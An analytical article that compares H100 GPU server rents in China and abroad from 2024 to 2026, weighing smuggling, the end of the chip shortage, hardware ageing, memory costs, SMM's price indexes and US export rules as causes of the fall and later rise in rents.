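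Smugglers may have become more capable since. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a repost of a Financial Times investigation from July 2025, puts sales of restricted chips at over $1 billion in three months, based on contracts and people who knew of the deals. That figure is far better evidence that smugglers were getting chips past the export controls than the rent of an A100. Nvidia replied that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition", though it had an obvious interest in playing down the trade.

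### A worldwide decline

Rents also fell in countries with no export controls to evade. In October 2024, Eugene Cheah, who co-founded a company that runs AI models for customers, wrote in *$2 H100s* that an H100 first rented for about $4.70 per GPU-hour and went for over $8 at the height of the shortage in 2023. By the start of 2024, he wrote, several providers charged about $2.85, and by October several resale markets were offering H100s for less than $2.

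Cheah gave similar reasons for the fall in rents. Start-ups had committed to three- to five-year leases in 2023, sometimes paying half or more of the cost up front. Many then decided to adapt free models such as Meta's Llama 3 instead of training their own, and sublet the servers they no longer needed. At the same time, chips that Nvidia had delivered six months late came onto the market, and the biggest AI companies were leaving rented clusters for their own data centres. Cheah also found that rents differed by cluster size, and he expected large clusters with fast networking to keep renting for $2.90 or more.

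Converted at 7.14 yuan to the dollar, foreign rents can be set beside Chinese ones:

$2.85 × 5,760 × 7.14 ≈ 117,000 yuan a month

$2.00 × 5,760 × 7.14 ≈ 82,000 yuan a month

Chinese sellers were asking between 2% and 54% more than the foreign price in early 2024, but about 9% less by October. Foreign rents fell by 30% over that period. The same percentage fall in China would have lowered rents from between 120,000 and 180,000 yuan to between 84,000 and 126,000, but the actual rent in October was 75,000. By this measure, the worldwide decline matches about 80% of the Chinese fall if rents started at 120,000 yuan, and about half if they started at 180,000.

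That makes it the largest part of the explanation, but the calculation depends heavily on Cheah's later price. In August 2024 he found small amounts of H100 time, for days or weeks, at $1 to $2. At $1.50, foreign rents would have fallen by 47%, nearly matching the Chinese decline measured from the middle of the range. Even a matching fall would not prove that foreign prices pulled Chinese ones down. Chinese companies could rent abroad, which connected the two markets, but the spread of good free models also reduced the demand for training in both places.

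Some in the industry regard falling rents as normal ageing. Under the rule from 36Kr's industry veteran, an 80% drop over five years, rents would fall by only 24% in ten months and take almost 26 months to halve. The rule can explain the fall in China between early 2024 and October only if ageing is counted from the H100's release in 2022. Two years of ageing from the autumn of 2022 would lower rents by 47%, close to the 50% fall calculated from the middle of 36Kr's range.

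But starting in 2022 changes the claim, because rents did not fall steadily from the chip's release. They rose in 2023, because chips were scarce, and then fell quickly. Ageing might explain roughly where the rent ended up, but the end of the shortage is needed to explain why so much of the fall came in ten months. Even abroad, rents fell faster than the rule implies. Starting from $4.70 in March 2023, when Cheah says the H100 arrived, the rule gives about $2.80 by October 2024, well above the $2 he found.

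### Why the rent alone cannot settle it

A lower rent can mean that there are more servers, fewer willing tenants, or both. Suppose that every server finds a tenant, and let *S* be the number of servers, *P* the rent and *D* the strength of demand, each measured against its level a year earlier. Let *e* be the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which tenants increase the number of servers they rent when the rent falls by 1%. Then:

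*D* = *S* × *P*^*e*

China's AI computing capacity grew by 74% in 2024, according to a report by the research company IDC and the server maker Inspur, quoted in Litong's reply, so *S* is 1.74. If rents halved, *P* is 0.5. With an elasticity of 1, demand must have fallen by 13%. With an elasticity of 2 it fell by 56%, and with an elasticity of 0.5 it rose by 23%. Nobody has measured the elasticity for Chinese GPU servers, so the same fall in rents is consistent with either a steep fall in demand or healthy growth. The 74% is also an imperfect measure of rental supply, since it includes servers that large companies bought for themselves.

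Counts of rented servers would help show why rents fell. The number of H100 servers with paying tenants should have risen as rents dropped if smuggled chips drove the fall, and stagnated or shrunk if companies had stopped training models. Occupancy, recorded separately for large clusters and small lots, would show whether the empty centres were competing for the same tenants as Litong. Comparing Chinese and foreign rents for the same chip and lease length would help separate Chinese causes from worldwide ones, but researchers would still need the server counts, because extra chips in China and a shortage of Chinese tenants would both narrow the gap between those rents.

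## The rise in rents during 2026

The monthly rent for a server with eight H100 chips in the region around Beijing and Tianjin rose 48%, from 65,000 yuan in June 2026 to 96,000 in November, according to 中财网's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026), a short summary of brokers' research. The November rent was 28% above the 75,000 yuan of October 2024, but 20% below the bottom of the early-2024 range and 47% below the top.

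Rents had started to recover well before June. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges*, from April, cites a Chinese press report that H100 rents had risen 20% to 30% since October 2025. A source in the server business said the typical rent before the rise was 50,000 to 60,000 yuan, with occasional lows of 40,000 to 50,000. These figures help fill the gap in the H100 record for 2025. The typical rent was a little below the 62,000 yuan implied by the Shenzhen institutes' contract, which suggests that rents kept falling for about a year after October 2024.

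The same source put the rent in spring 2026 at 80,000 to 90,000 yuan. This includes space in a data-centre rack, which the earlier range apparently does not, so the difference of 50 to 60% would overstate the rise. A rise of 20 to 30% would have brought the bare rent to between 60,000 and 78,000 yuan, leaving 12,000 to 20,000 for the rack. That is plausible, because 中华网's *算力租赁到托管的临界点* (2026), an article promoting a hosting company, puts rack space and electricity for an A100 server at about 10,000 yuan a month, and an H100 server needs considerably more power.

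The June figure of 65,000 yuan may make the later rise look too steep. On 8 July most sellers were asking 75,000 to 80,000 yuan for an H100 server, according to SMM's *Two buyers each seek 128 H100 units; suppliers question authenticity* (2026). A regional operator was offering to pay only 65,000 to 68,000, and suppliers usually refused that price. So 65,000 looks more like a buyer's offer than a seller's quote. The rise from the July quotes to 96,000 is 20 to 28%. 中财网 does not say which kind of price it used in either month.

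The hosting company's article gives October rents of 60,000 to 104,000 yuan for an H100 server and 32,000 to 52,000 for an A100 server. The ranges are too wide to confirm much, and the company wants renting to look expensive. Still, the bottom of the A100 range is 25% above what the Shenzhen institutes paid for an A800 server a year earlier.

### Too few H100s, too many Ascends

In July a supplier in Inner Mongolia asked 80,000 yuan a month for its H100 servers, which the prospective tenant considered high. That tenant and a buyer in Hangzhou each wanted 128 servers, or 1,024 chips. A computing company told SMM that no single supplier could deliver that many as one cluster. The available lots were smaller, such as 32 servers in Inner Mongolia and 64 in Xinjiang that were due to start operating in August.

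SMM doubted that the two orders reflected real demand, partly because 128 servers were far more than a company needed to run the full version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model. That reason is weak because a company with many users would run many copies of the model. But two enquiries for the same scarce servers can easily make demand look larger than it is.

Huawei's chips were much easier to rent. One operator was asking 13,500 yuan a month for a server with eight Ascend 910B2 chips and another about 15,000, and SMM still called it a buyer's market. The main obstacle for one operator was location rather than price. Interested companies wanted to connect the servers to clusters in their own data centres, but the machines were in distant computing centres and difficult to move. The newer Ascend 910C, however, was in short supply.

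Rents for servers with the RTX 4090 had recovered only slightly. In July, a cloud company rented one out for 7,000 yuan a month, near the bottom of the market range of 6,800 to 8,800, saying it had "no choice". KrASIA had reported rents of 7,000 to 8,000 yuan in October 2024.

Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, said at an industry meeting in November that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time". Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* describes mismatches between chips, regions and times of use. An average rent for all Chinese servers would hide these differences.

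### How SMM's indexes work

SMM launched the first of its price series on 3 July in an attempt to replace scattered quotes with a fixed method (SMM, 2026). The series uses both completed rentals and public listings. It sorts prices by the chip and its memory, the form in which the customer rents it, the region and the billing terms. One category, for example, covers servers with several 24-gigabyte RTX 4090 cards, rented on demand in the Yangtze River Delta. SMM warns that its most detailed categories have more missing data than the broad ones.

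Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* describes the system in two stages. SMM first publishes a daily low, high and volume-weighted average for each combination of chip, region and lease term. It then converts the prices of different chips into a price per H100-equivalent and combines them. In outline:

composite = sum of *w* × (*p* ÷ *k*) over all chips

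Here *p* is the rent of one chip for an hour, *k* is the number of H100s the chip counts as, and *w* is its weight in the index. The composite covers the H100, A100, H20, Ascend 910B series and RTX 4090. The launch notice by SMM (2026) does not include the conversion factors or the weights.

On 20 November the composite stood at 16.535 yuan per GPU-hour:

16.535 × 5,760 ≈ 95,200 yuan a month

Without the 13% value-added tax, this is about 84,300 yuan. The figure is for a whole server on a lease of at least a month, with delivery within two weeks.

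The composite is very close to the 96,000 yuan reported for H100 servers around Beijing, but it does not confirm that rent, because it combines the rents of different chips. An Ascend 910B2 server rents for 13,500 yuan a month, or 2.34 yuan an hour for each of its eight chips. If SMM counted each chip as a third of an H100, it would enter the index at 7 yuan, less than half the composite. Other chips would then have to be above the composite to balance it. The H20 may be one of them, since it has a lot of memory for its modest computing power. The composite could also rise because A100 rents rose, even if H100 rents did not change. SMM cautions that the index is not the transaction price of any one chip.

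### Why rents rose

Most accounts of the rise start with growth in AI use, usually measured in tokens, the fragments of text or other data that models process. TrendForce cites Chinese government figures showing that daily use rose from 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to over 140 trillion by March 2026. It attributes much of the growth to image and video generators and to agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps.

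Token counts greatly overstate the demand for rented servers. 中财网 puts daily use at 175 trillion tokens. At SMM's average price of 13.495 yuan per million tokens, a year's use would cost about 860 billion yuan, over three times the 260 billion that 中财网 expects for the whole Chinese rental market in 2026. Many of the tokens must have been free, sold far below SMM's average price, or processed on chips that companies owned. Demand clearly grew, but these counts don't show how many more servers companies wanted to rent.

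Servers also became more expensive to build. SemiAnalysis reports that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were heading towards four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters. This reduced the supply of servers for rent and made existing ones more valuable. According to TrendForce, an H200 server that cost 2.45 million yuan in February 2025 was worth 3 million after more than a year of use.

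The large Chinese cloud companies passed on some of these costs. Alibaba raised prices for products based on AI chips by 5 to 34% in April, and Tencent raised its list prices for AI computing by 5% in May. JD Cloud promised to leave its main prices unchanged.

Stricter enforcement may have reduced the supply of smuggled chips. Earlier in 2026, US prosecutors charged several senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers into China. The charges gave resellers good reason to be more careful, but they are not enough to estimate how much the supply fell.

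Chinese companies also began to lose access to servers abroad. On 3 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. According to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), the rule applied only to new contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff passed it on by word of mouth. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the rule to the news agency AFP.

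The US government went further on 19 November, when a new rule on remote access took effect. Until then, a Chinese company could rent abroad a chip that it could not legally buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. The rule covers data centres in five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, according to the Financial Times. These data centres now need a US licence to buy advanced chips if they provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. A week later, CNBC reported that some sellers were refusing to supply any cloud company that would rent the chips to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

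Both restrictions came too late to explain most of the rise. They could have pushed up the November rent by sending Chinese tenants back to the mainland, but H100 rents had been rising for a year by then. The growth in AI use and the high price of parts fit the timing better.

### The premium on new chips

The restrictions seem to have had a larger effect on the price of Nvidia's newest chips. In late November, traders in Shenzhen were asking up to $3.4 million, or about 24 million yuan, for a server with B300 chips. According to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026), this was five to six times the US price, which implies a US price of roughly $570,000 to $680,000. At the height of the 2023 black market, buyers of H100 servers paid only 40 to 50% above the official price.

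The price also seems to have risen quickly. On 9 November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gave a black-market price of $2.8 million. If that was for the same kind of server, the top price rose 21% in just over two weeks.

Outside China, B300 rents fell from $7.72 per GPU-hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to the start-up Liquid Compute, though they were still above the $4.55 of a year earlier. The company's chief executive told Bloomberg that data centres in Asia were looking for American customers for capacity meant for Chinese ones (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*). Some owners were selling the chips instead. Thousands of B300s went up for sale after the remote-access rule took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia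 B300s hit resale*.

SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the B300 and the related GB300 fell 10% in November, according to 金融界's *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%* (2026). Elon Musk replied that only clusters with slower networks and up to about 5,000 chips had become cheaper, and that rents for large, fast clusters were still rising sharply. Musk had a financial interest in these rents, because his company SpaceX was looking for GB300s to rent and had computing power to let.

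At $7.19 per GPU-hour, a B300 server earns about $41,400 a month. Before running costs, that would cover the US purchase price in 14 to 16 months, but the Shenzhen price of $3.4 million would take 82 months. Anyone paying the Shenzhen price must therefore expect much higher rents in China or want the chips for their own work. The five- to sixfold premium applies to buying a server, and there is no comparable Chinese rent to show whether tenants pay a similar premium.

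### Chinese and foreign rents compared

H100 rents rose abroad too. According to SemiAnalysis, the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. 中财网 gave a price of $2.40 in a July note. By 16 October, an index of completed rentals was at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

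Rents for other chips followed broadly the same path, though the sources disagree about the early months. 华商网's *英伟达H200租赁价暴涨143%* (2026) relays a report by the venture capital firm a16z that H200 rents rose 143% between the start of the year and October. In that report, H100 rents fell by as much as 23% in the first quarter before recovering, whereas SemiAnalysis reports that contract rents rose throughout that quarter. The two sources may have tracked different leases. Later in the year, rents rose faster on short leases than on long ones, at least for Nvidia's B200. Its spot rent rose 28% from May to November, while rents on two-year contracts rose 14%, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*.

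*英伟达GPU租赁价格上涨，摩尔、寒武纪、壁仞等国产算力股走强* (张, 2026) reports that Nvidia told investors in November some customers had renewed multi-year contracts for H100-generation chips at up to twice the old price. Twice the old price is the upper limit rather than a typical figure, and Nvidia benefits if buyers believe its chips hold their value.

The table pairs Chinese H100 rents with foreign ones from about the same date, again at 7.14 yuan to the dollar.

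| Date | Chinese rent (yuan per month) | Chinese rent ($ per GPU-hour) | Foreign rent ($ per GPU-hour) | Chinese rent lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around October 2025 | 50,000–60,000 | 1.22–1.46 | 1.70, one-year contract | 14–28% |
| March–April 2026 | 80,000–90,000, rack included | 1.95–2.19 | 2.35, one-year contract | 7–17% |
| July 2026 | 75,000–80,000 | 1.82–1.95 | 2.40, one-year contract | 19–24% |
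| October–November 2026 | 96,000 | 2.33 | 2.74, completed rentals | 15% |

The H100 was cheaper to rent in China on every date, but the size of the gap is uncertain. If the November rent includes 13% tax, the gap before tax is 25%. A stronger yuan would narrow the gap. At 6.8 yuan to the dollar, the Chinese rent with tax is $2.45, or 11% below the foreign rent. Chinese quotes often leave out maintenance, which foreign cloud companies may include. The lease terms also differ. Since September SMM (2026) has also published list prices for H100 and H200 servers in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, both for on-demand use and for one- and three-year commitments. These would allow a closer comparison with mainland rents on the same terms.

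The parallel rise in Chinese and foreign rents makes it more likely that the earlier fall had a worldwide cause. From late 2025 to autumn 2026, H100 rents rose by 60 to 92% in China and about 61% abroad, although the foreign figure combines two different measures. Chinese and foreign rents had also fallen together in 2024. A cause confined to China would not easily explain both movements.

The rise in rents makes the building boom look less important as a cause of the earlier fall. Many centres from the 2024 wave of tenders should have opened by mid-2026, yet H100 rents had been rising since late 2025. Some of those centres also could not have added H100s, because the Chinese government banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres in late 2025. Overbuilding better explains the low rents for Ascend 910B2 servers, which still had few renters in distant computing centres.

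Ordinary ageing is the explanation that fits the rise least well. An industry veteran gave 36Kr a rule of an 80% drop over five years. At that rate, a rent of 75,000 yuan in October 2024 would have fallen to about 38,000 by November 2026. The reported rent was two and a half times that, although the chips were two years older.

Smuggling tripled in 2025 by Epoch AI's central estimate, which could have helped to lower rents that year, and tighter enforcement could have helped to raise them in 2026. But if enforcement had made H100s much scarcer in China than elsewhere, the gap with foreign rents should have closed, and the table shows no clear sign of that. Cheap H100s also do not prove that the export controls had failed. In November 2026 an H100 still cost less to rent in China than abroad, but a B300 server cost five or six times as much to buy.
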